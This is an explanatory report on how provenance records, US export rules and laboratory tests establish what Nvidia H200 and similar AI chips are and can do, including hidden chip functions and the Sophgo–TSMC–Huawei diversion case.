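# Certified origin and hidden functions in AI chips under export control

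## What certified origin says about an AI chip and what it leaves out

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H200, a data-centre chip and the example used here. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. To ship one there, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

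To decide on a licence, officials need to know what the chip is, how powerful it is and who will end up with it. They learn most of this from documents such as the designer's datasheet, a statement from the factory and the buyer's declaration. Records like these make up the chip's provenance, the documented history of who designed, fabricated, packaged, sold and held it. When an accredited or approved party vouches for part of that history, its statement is a certificate of origin in the broad sense, or certified origin for short.

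Provenance covers a chip's history, but governments also care about what the chip can do, including anything undocumented. A processor with tens of billions of transistors has room for a function that isn't in its datasheet, and even a flawless chain of custody would not remove it.

### From design file to data centre

Engineers describe the circuit of an H200 in code, and software turns the code into a layout file, in a format called GDSII or GDS, that fixes the shapes on every layer of the chip. Nvidia sends this file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by others. It has little choice of foundry for a chip this advanced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, with Nvidia dominant in design and Taiwan's TSMC in fabrication. The layout file describes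 the circuit in full and is a trade secret. The design stage also produces a datasheet, a page or two of performance figures for customers, and export officials work mainly with that.

The foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers, which machines later saw into dies, each carrying one copy of the circuit. Its production records tie a batch of wafers to a design file, a manufacturing process and a date. The foundry can also estimate how many transistors a die holds, a number that matters under US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives two methods. The quick method is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 800 square millimetres has an estimated 80 billion transistors,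 which may be well above the true count. For close cases, the foundry may run design-verification software on the GDS file. Either method gives the foundry a measure of the circuit's size but doesn't show what the circuit is for.

Next, a packaging company (known as an OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) or the foundry itself mounts the die next to stacks of fast memory, encloses them in a package and tests the finished part. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. The packaging company's documents are test logs and, where the export rules require one, an attestation of the finished part's transistor count and whether it contains high-bandwidth memory. Engineers design the tests to find manufacturing faults that stop a chip from doing something it should, and they had no reason to check whether it does anything extra.

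The chip also gets its settings around the time of final testing. Some are in fuses, elements that the factory sets once to fix a chip's identity or switch off part of it. Others are in firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls its features, which the maker can replace long after the sale. The records from this step are a version number and a cryptographic signature showing that the firmware came from the maker. Export paperwork covers little of this. The attestations in the 2025 rule cover performance figures, transistor counts and memory, but not fuse settings or firmware versions.

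Server makers then put H200s onto boards in groups of four or eight and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Their records are parts lists and serial numbers. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Each sale gives smugglers another opportunity. Most of the route lies outside the United States, which makes diversion harder for American investigators to see. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia.

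Each sale produces an invoice and shipping papers, and an export from the United States also produces a government filing. Under a 2008 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, the filing includes the licence number or other authority for the shipment and the item's control number where the rules call for one. It also describes the item in the terms of the control list, so the description is about as coarse as the list.

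Companies used to rely on employees to cover the gaps between these documents. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method was expensive and open to abuse, and it seems unlikely to work for millions of chips.

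### Licences and end-use verification

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), relatively few exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) require a licence, and the requirement depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the end user and the end use. The exporter first classifies the item against the control list, where advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. An exporter who is unsure of the classification can ask BIS for help.

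Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an applicant for a licence to send H200s to China must state the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power draw and the speed of its links to other chips. The applicant must also explain any change to the specifications since the model's launch and how the customer will prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Nearly all of this information comes from parties who want the sale to go through. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate.

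End-use verification means checking that a chip is in the place and with the party named in the licence. BIS does this through end-use checks. According to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, officials visit a company involved in a sale and judge whether it can be trusted with US goods. They can do this before BIS grants the licence or after the goods have shipped.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. An analyst searches shipping and licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. BIS then notifies the foreign government or company and arranges a visit, and an officer visits the site, collects evidence and proposes a rating. "Favorable" means the user is complying with the licence, "unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion,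 and "unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the business. A supervisor decides the final rating, and parties rated unfavorable or unverified are supposed to go onto a watch list.

The audit covered checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so its numbers are not specific to AI chips, though the agency uses the same general process for its other checks. Of 676 checks, officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94, or about one in seven, unverified. The auditors also found analysts using manual searches and spreadsheets to work through millions of shipping records. One analyst looked at transactions 12 months old, another at transactions up to five years old.

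Better software and clearer procedures would fix much of that without changing what an end-use check covers. An officer on site can count servers, read serial numbers and ask what the machines are running. The fuses and firmware inside the chips are not visible, and the procedure does not require anyone to examine them.

### Total processing performance

The main US measure of a chip's power is total processing performance, or TPP. The 2025 rule defines it as

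TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. The operation in question is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these that the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because industry convention counts one multiplication and one addition as two operations. Datasheets already follow that convention, so in practice one takes the operations figure from the datasheet and multiplies it by the bit length, meaning the length of the longer number going into the multiplication.

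Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on a common scale, because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. If the totals still differ, the highest one counts.

For the H200, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2023) qualifies the number: "With sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut in which the hardware skips multiplications by zero, and it works only on matrices with enough zeros in the right places. The datasheet for the older H100, a chip with the same 8-bit figure, spells out the effect: without sparsity, Nvidia notes, the values are half as large. US rules count only dense matrices, the ones without the shortcut. So the calculation runs

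3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations a second,

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

or about 15,800. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers gives the same answer, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H200's best 64-bit rate is 67 trillion a second, which yields only 4,288, so the 8-bit and 16-bit result stands.

The footnote matters because anyone who took 3,958 for the dense figure would calculate a TPP of 31,664, far above the ceiling of 21,000. BIS will consider such chips for China, case by case, only below that ceiling.

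The rule bases TPP on the highest rate theoretically possible, but assumes that this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its own literature. The TPP figure officials usually see is therefore calculated from the manufacturer's claims. For the H200, it describes the chip Nvidia advertises and doesn't show whether a particular chip matches that description.

### Genuine, as declared, and nothing else

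People who call a chip "verified" may mean that it is genuine, that it does what its maker has declared, or that it does nothing else.

Calling an H200 genuine is a claim about its history, namely that Nvidia designed it, TSMC fabricated it, and nobody swapped it for another part on the way. Certified origin is directly relevant to this claim, as are serial numbers and a secret key inside the chip that it can use to sign a message showing its identity.

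An engineer can measure whether the chip does what is declared. They can run dense 8-bit arithmetic on it to see how close it gets to 1,979 trillion operations a second, then fill its memory and time the transfers. BIS has moved some way toward this kind of testing with its 2026 rule, which has an outside laboratory test samples of the chips before they leave for China. Origin papers support the declared performance only by inference. If the chip is a real H200 and Nvidia's datasheet is accurate, the chip should perform as the datasheet states.

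The claim that a chip does nothing else is different because it covers every possible input, sequence of commands and operating condition. Benchmarks test only a few of these, and a certificate of origin tests none.

One of these claims can be true of a chip while another is false. A competent counterfeit might match the datasheet, while a defect might cause a genuine chip to fall short of it. A chip with valid papers and excellent benchmark results might still have an open test port that its maker forgot to document.

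Origin is still some evidence about hidden functions, because it narrows the list of people who could have put one there. If reliable records show that only Nvidia, TSMC and one packaging company ever handled a die, a buyer can rule out tampering by a reseller. One of those three companies could still have added a hidden function, deliberately or by oversight, and a better certificate cannot rule that out, because the chip's origin documents would be accurate either way.

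### Four kinds of hidden function

A hidden function is anything a chip can do that its maker has not declared, regardless of motive. Most hidden functions probably have mundane origins. They fall into four kinds, which differ in who benefits and in what it would take to find them.

The most common hidden function is capacity that the maker has switched off and someone else could restore. Chipmakers routinely disable parts of a die, either because those parts are faulty or to sell the same silicon as a cheaper product. Suppose a die has 20 identical units, each adding 300 points of TPP, and the maker ships it with 15 of them working. The declared total is 4,500, just under the 4,800 at which the strictest US controls begin. If the buyer can turn the other five back on, the total is 6,000. Whether the buyer can do so depends on how the maker disabled them. A fuse is meant to be permanent,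 but a firmware setting can be undone by changing the firmware. The definition of TPP does not mention disabled units. One could argue that "theoretically possible" performance includes them, but a figure taken from a brochure would leave them out.

Some hidden functions are debug and management features left out of the documentation. Engineers need to stop a chip mid-calculation and read its internal state to fix their designs, and data-centre operators want to reset chips and limit their power use remotely. These features are built for legitimate purposes, but if they remain undocumented in a finished product, they give control to anyone who learns how to reach them, and the chip's owner may not know about them.

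A hardware trojan is a deliberate circuit change that adds a harmful function, which stays dormant until triggered. It could be inserted by an employee of the designer, a supplier of a ready-made circuit block, or someone at the foundry with access to the layout file. Provenance is most useful against this threat because it identifies everyone who had the opportunity to insert a trojan, though it cannot show that any of them did.

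Finally, a chip may contain a function that falsifies the result of a check. The chip could detect a known benchmark and hold its speed to the declared level until the test is over. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. A chip could also misreport its identity or the firmware it is running. This kind of function is worse than its direct effects suggest, because it makes the evidence about all the other kinds unreliable. For example, an inspector cannot rule out restored capacity by relying on a chip's own report if that report may be false.

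These categories can overlap. An undocumented debug command might turn the disabled units back on, and a trojan might exist only to falsify a location report.

### What each government fears

An exporting state worries first about diversion, where the chip matches its papers but ends up with someone else. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from the schemes that investigators caught. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence against smuggling, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling." The exporting state also worries about undeclared capability, where the customer gets a stronger chip than the one the state licensed.

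Both worries are reasons to build checks into the chip itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips. The options in the draft are facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chip whose travel time limits how far it can be from a known server. As of November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that people at Nvidia had told him privately that they could do it.

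Some proposals go beyond tracking. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), outlines a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware is valid and up to date and, where required, that the chip holds a current operating licence. This licence is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

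To an importing state, that is a foreign government's off switch. Chinese authorities raised this concern in 2025 about the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. CNAS argues that its scheme needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure "back doors", and in principle that is right, since a module that everyone knows about is not a hidden function. O'Gara and colleagues are more openly concerned, noting that reliable location reports could allow the deactivation of chips in countries under export control and warning that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, raises the question of whether foreign customers would keep trusting American technology that contained such controls.

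A buyer who has read the module's specification knows what the module is supposed to do but still has to trust that it does nothing else. The module also has to resist tampering by whoever holds the chip, or a smuggler could disable it, and the same defences would obstruct an importing state's engineers who wanted to look inside. Because the CNAS design would force users to install firmware updates that fix security flaws, a chip that passed inspection on arrival could behave differently after the next update.

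## What US export rules accept as proof of what a chip can do

Two rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) show what evidence about a chip US regulators accept. The foundry rule of January 2025 applies when a foundry or packaging company ships chips for the customer that designed them. The H200 rule of January 2026 applies when a company wants to export H200s or similar chips to China. Under both, BIS relies mostly on figures that companies supply, though the H200 rule adds a laboratory test.

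### Why the customer's word was not enough

Before 2025, a foundry relied largely on the customer to say whether the finished product would be an export-controlled AI chip. BIS had published a list of red flags, such as a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked fast memory that sits next to the die in an H200. A foundry that found a red flag had to investigate. If it couldn't resolve the concern, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

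The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened this system after dies made by TSMC turned up in AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions. In the foundry rule, BIS (2025) explained that the red flags had fallen short because customers could misstate a chip's performance, and that it had seen persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. The red flag gave foundries no guidance about chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which could still be powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order dies just under the limit and pay a packaging company to combine them into a product above it, without the foundry seeing.

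BIS doubted that a foundry could determine a chip's performance itself, even though it holds the complete layout file. The file is confidential, and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse it. Even if the foundry is free to analyse the file, it can be hard to work out a chip's performance from its design. BIS therefore preferred two measures that a company can check without understanding the circuit. One is the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology), which the foundry knows because it runs the process. The other is the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can establish together.

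BIS was writing about performance, which the designer declares and which follows from the circuit's structure. If a foundry struggles to determine even performance from the design, it is unlikely to find an undeclared function, because it wouldn't know what to look for.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

The foundry rule covers any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that it is an AI chip for data centres and belongs under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the control list entry. This presumption also covers many harmless chips, including phone and laptop processors, so companies need a way to show that a chip doesn't belong under 3A090.a.

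A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres,

counting only logic dies with non-planar transistors. This second test catches chips that are small but powerful for their size. A chip with the H200's TPP of 15,832 on a die of 800 square millimetres would have a density of 19.8.

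Switching off part of a chip lowers both numbers, because the disabled area still counts as die area. Suppose the chip in the earlier example, with five of its 20 units switched off, has an 800-square-millimetre die. Its density is 7.5 with all 20 units running and 5.6 with 15. Switching off the five units takes the chip below both limits and moves it from 3A090.a to 3A090.b, where the controls are milder. Turning them back on would make the 3A090.b classification wrong.

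BIS accepts three kinds of evidence against the presumption:

1. If the chip's designer is approved or authorised, the designer can supply a datasheet or other statement showing that TPP and performance density are below the limits of 3A090.a.
2. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), the foundry can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
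3. If a packaging company on the approved list packages the chip, that company can make the same attestation about transistors.

Outside these three cases, a foundry may not rely on a statement from the end user or anyone else in the sale.

### Approved designers and packaging companies

The original list of approved designers had 33 names. It included the main American AI chip designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Cerebras, as well as Apple, Boeing, Sony and the payments company Block. The list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including specialists such as Amkor and ASE and foundries that do their own packaging, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

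A committee of officials from several agencies decides who joins. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee considers an applicant's record of legitimate sales and compliance with export rules, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies, and its home country's export controls. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country are not eligible, on the reasoning that they could be pressured to give foundries false information. Officials may visit an applicant before approving it, but the criteria don't require them to examine its chips.

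Approval is a judgement about a company. If a designer is approved, the rules accept its datasheet as proof, and nobody has to count transistors. The designer knows the chip best and has a lot to lose by lying. But it states only two numbers, and stating them honestly doesn't reveal a debug feature that its engineers forgot to document.

"Authorised" designers are companies that BIS hasn't vetted in this way but are based in Taiwan or in countries on two lists of US partners. BIS asks for more information about them, so every quarter the foundry must report the designer's name and address, the products it bought and the quantities. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on US screening lists, and whether anything about the order looks odd, such as a freight company as the final destination or a customer paying too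 much. These questions all concern the customer and are well suited to finding a shell company.

### What a transistor count can show

The limits for an attestation depend on the year of shipment and on whether the package contains HBM.

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no figure given |
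| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap for 2028 looks like an oversight, and presumably the limit of 35 billion carries over.

The count covers all the advanced logic dies in the finished package, so combining small dies later does not avoid the limit. On a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, two dies of 160 square millimetres count as 32 billion, and the package fails even though each die would pass alone. The quick method of multiplying area by density tends to overestimate the count, so its errors are more likely to hold up harmless chips. A company that counts from the layout file instead may face the confidentiality clauses that BIS complained about.

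A transistor count has one clear advantage over a datasheet for an exporting state that fears undeclared capability, because it includes disabled circuits. In the example with 20 units, all 20 contribute to the total even if the maker has switched off five, and firmware can't change the total after the sale.

A hardware trojan of a few thousand transistors would not change the quick estimate if the die stayed the same size. Software that counts transistors in the layout file would include the trojan's, but the company only has to show that the total is below the limit and has no exact number to compare it with.

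Even as a guide to performance, the transistor count is rough. If a packaged chip is below the limit of 30 billion transistors, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "very unlikely such item is an advanced AI IC". That is probably true of most commercial designs, but a designer could stay just under the limit while using circuits with the performance density of 19.8 calculated above. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, such a chip would take up just under 300 square millimetres and have a TPP of about 5,900, well over 4,800. On a process with twice the transistor density, the same number of transistors would fit into 150 square millimetres. If performance per square millimetre stayed the same, the TPP would be about 3,000, still above the 1,600 at which the density test applies.

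These figures are idealised, because a real chip also needs space for memory circuits and connections. They still suggest that a determined designer could make a controlled chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and put many such chips into one server.

### The foundry rule since April 2026

The foundry rule took effect on 16 January 2025 and is still in force. Companies had to comply from 31 January. It is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by BIS the same week, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

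As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the foundry rule, a company that couldn't overcome the presumption needed a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world. That worldwide requirement came from the Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in effect since 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. In those five countries, sales to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

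Qualifying as an authorised designer has become harder. Until 13 April 2026, a company in Taiwan or a partner country qualified if it had no parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau and agreed to the quarterly reports. Since then, under the original text of the rule, it has also had to apply for full approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies. A designer that applied on 14 April would lose that status on 11 October unless BIS approved it by then. BIS wanted most designers on the approved list so that the government would vet them directly.

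The November rule stopped accepting transistor counts for some designers, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade-press article. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in a country of concern or one of the five added countries, only the designer's status matters, and neither the foundry nor an approved packaging company can overcome the presumption by counting transistors. 이 reports that the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit. Small chip designers without approval had been the main users of these exceptions, and six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, so Korean industry expects to lose business.

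In 2025, BIS favoured transistor counts because a company could verify them. It now accepts them only where it has less reason to distrust the designer. A count from an approved packaging company is just as accurate for a chip from Singapore as for one from Germany, so BIS must have other doubts, either about what a correct count proves or about where the chip will go next. Under the 2025 criteria, a Chinese designer can't join the approved list and so can't overcome the presumption, but a designer in Singapore without a Chinese parent can still apply.

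### The laboratory test for H200s

The H200 far exceeds the limits of 3A090.a, so exporters need a license to send it to China. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial. Under the H200 rule, it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, about three-quarters of each ceiling. AMD's MI325X also qualifies for case-by-case review.

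Many of the conditions concern trade. The applicant must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that the combined TPP of the product's exports to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. It must also name any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, and certify that the chips have no military end use.

The main technical evidence comes from an independent laboratory, which reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and to do the testing there. It can't be under Chinese control, own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export except its fee. It must have the expertise to confirm that four figures are at or below the values in the licence application:

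- total processing performance;
- total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the chip and all of its memory;
- interconnect bandwidth, the combined speed of the chip's links to the outside in both directions;
- copackaged DRAM capacity, the amount of memory inside the chip's package.

Peak power draw, which the applicant also has to declare, is not on this list.

These requirements improve on a datasheet because someone without a stake in the sale handles the actual chips and could discover that a box labelled H200 contains something else. However, BIS leaves the method to the laboratory and does not specify a benchmark, measuring equipment or level of accuracy.

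It also sets no sample size. The laboratory doesn't have to test every chip and can choose a representative sample from each batch. If a fraction p of a large batch is wrong, a random sample of n chips misses all of the wrong ones with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips are more powerful than the licence allows, a sample of 50 would miss them about 60 per cent of the time, and the laboratory would need to test 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all the chips have the same undeclared function, sample size matters much less than whether anyone looks for that function.

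The phrase "at or below" causes a different problem, because a benchmark shows only a speed that the chip reached, and the chip might be capable of more. Real workloads usually fall short of the theoretical peak, so a genuine H200 should score below its declared TPP, but so would a chip whose performance was restricted during the test. The rule also keeps the usual definition of TPP, which rests on the manufacturer's claims. A laboratory could reasonably read its task as checking that the chip is a real H200 and performs roughly in line with Nvidia's datasheet.

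### "Performance and security"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a press release issued two days before the rule took effect, described the test more broadly than the rule does. It said that independent testing would verify a product's "performance and security", but the summary at the top of the rule mentions only "performance specifications". In the rule's conditions, "security" refers to the customer's security procedures and the physical protection of its building.

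Under the rule, the laboratory must confirm the chips' "technical capabilities and functions", but only those "described in the exporter's license application". If Nvidia's application described a security feature, the laboratory would have to confirm that the feature was as described. The rule does not require anyone to search for an undocumented command, an open debug port or a circuit that the application leaves out.

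A laboratory could choose to test more than the rule requires, and BIS, which has the power to confirm an applicant's claims, could order a deeper examination of a few chips. For now, a certificate under the H200 rule is evidence that the chip performs as declared, but very weak evidence that it does nothing else.

The test is even less useful to China. It is meant to keep the United States from selling too much computing power, and an American laboratory carries it out before export. A Chinese buyer worried about remote control could not learn whether a chip allows it from a certificate showing that the memory bandwidth was 4,800 gigabytes a second.

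### H200 shipments so far

The exporter must give BIS the name and US address of its testing laboratory, but the rule doesn't require anyone to publish them. No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it has tested H200s for China, and no test methods or results seem to have been published. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the laboratories run a few standard benchmarks or more thorough tests.

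The new policy covers only exports from the United States. H200 dies come from Taiwan, and shipments to China from Taiwan or other foreign countries still face a presumption of denial. A licensed chip therefore has to enter the United States, be tested and leave again. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), a news aggregator story, reports a tariff of 25 per cent of the value of H200s that pass through on their way to China.

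Few H200s went to China at first. On 14 July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin reported that a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). AiSeek says H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

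Approvals ran well ahead of deliveries. Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, noted that by mid-July the telecoms company ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the approved buyers. Beijing also has to allow the imports. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. No public total seems to exist for shipments since then.

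The quality of the review depends on the reviewers as well as the rule's wording. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved companies with empty offices and unknown addresses. A laboratory tests only the chips, so it cannot screen out doubtful buyers.

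### Remote access and the November rule

The November rule also covers chips that never enter China. In 2009, BIS had advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as bringing the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

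Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Online shops and social media companies can still use the chips to recommend products and posts. A data centre that was already above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if it wants to continue.

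Compliance depends on knowing who owns each customer and how much computing power it uses. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expect data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' ownership thoroughly. In its summary of the rule's changes, BIS lists no new examination of the chips or addition to the H200 laboratory test.

The threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the chips, so an error in the declared TPP of each chip is multiplied by the number of chips in the data centre. An operator could provide a Chinese company with 2,666 of the 20-unit chips, declared at 4,500 TPP each, and stay just under the threshold of 12 million. If someone had turned the disabled units back on, the same chips would provide almost 16 million TPP.

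## Cases in which suppliers and buyers were not what the records said

A licence is effective only if the companies it names are real and the chips go to the destinations listed in the paperwork. Since 2024, hardware analysts, prosecutors and reporters have found cases in which records were false about facts that provenance is supposed to establish: who had designed a chip, who was buying it or where it was going. As far as anyone knows, the chips in these cases had no hidden functions.

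### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

Huawei sells a line of AI processors called Ascend, a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. TechSpot reports, citing two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, that Huawei then gave its chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that could still order from TSMC, and that Sophgo passed them on to TSMC. In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company and says it ordered the wafers as if for its own products.

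Little about the order would have looked wrong at TSMC's factory. Sophgo was not on a US restricted list, and it supplied a layout file that TSMC could manufacture. TSMC's production records would have been correct about the factory, the process and the dates. The errors were in the information TSMC had to take from its customer about whose design it was and who would use the chips.

The scheme came to light in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses electronics, opened an Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC die inside. Analysts can often identify a die's manufacturer from its markings and from features typical of that manufacturer's process. According to PhoneArena, TechInsights alerted TSMC, which informed the Commerce Department, matched the die to Sophgo's design and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising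 export control concerns* that TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order that resembled Huawei's processor. Both accounts may be true, but they differ on how much credit TSMC's own screening deserves.

Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. That statement is hard to reconcile with the match between the dies.

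The select committee's letter says the October 2024 discovery covered both the 910B and the newer 910C. The letter seems to merge two analyses, because TechInsights (2025) announced its first results on the 910C only in August 2025.

Estimates of the number of dies vary. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* that US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the 910B and that Huawei now had all of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled over 2.9 million, The Decoder reports. The select committee, also relying on SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die if there were 2.9 million dies.

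Each 910C contains two of these dies, so Huawei could build at most 1.45 million 910Cs from the 2.9 million dies. SemiAnalysis thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production more than a shortage of dies. The stockpile is still large compared with the roughly 507,000 Ascend accelerators that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in all of 2024.

In January 2025, BIS issued the foundry rule and put Sophgo on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to US technology. TSMC also dropped other customers over similar concerns. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so the fine for $500 million of wafers could reach about $1 billion. In August 2026, almost two years after the teardown, the select committee still described that penalty as "potential".

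A certificate stating that TSMC had fabricated these dies would have been true and helpful, because TechInsights could identify the factory from the silicon but needed TSMC's files to identify the customer. The certificate about the designer failed, and TSMC had no independent way to check it.

### Servers sold through a front company

In the Sophgo case, the false records came at the start of the supply chain, while most known smuggling schemes involve genuine Nvidia chips and false records about the buyer.

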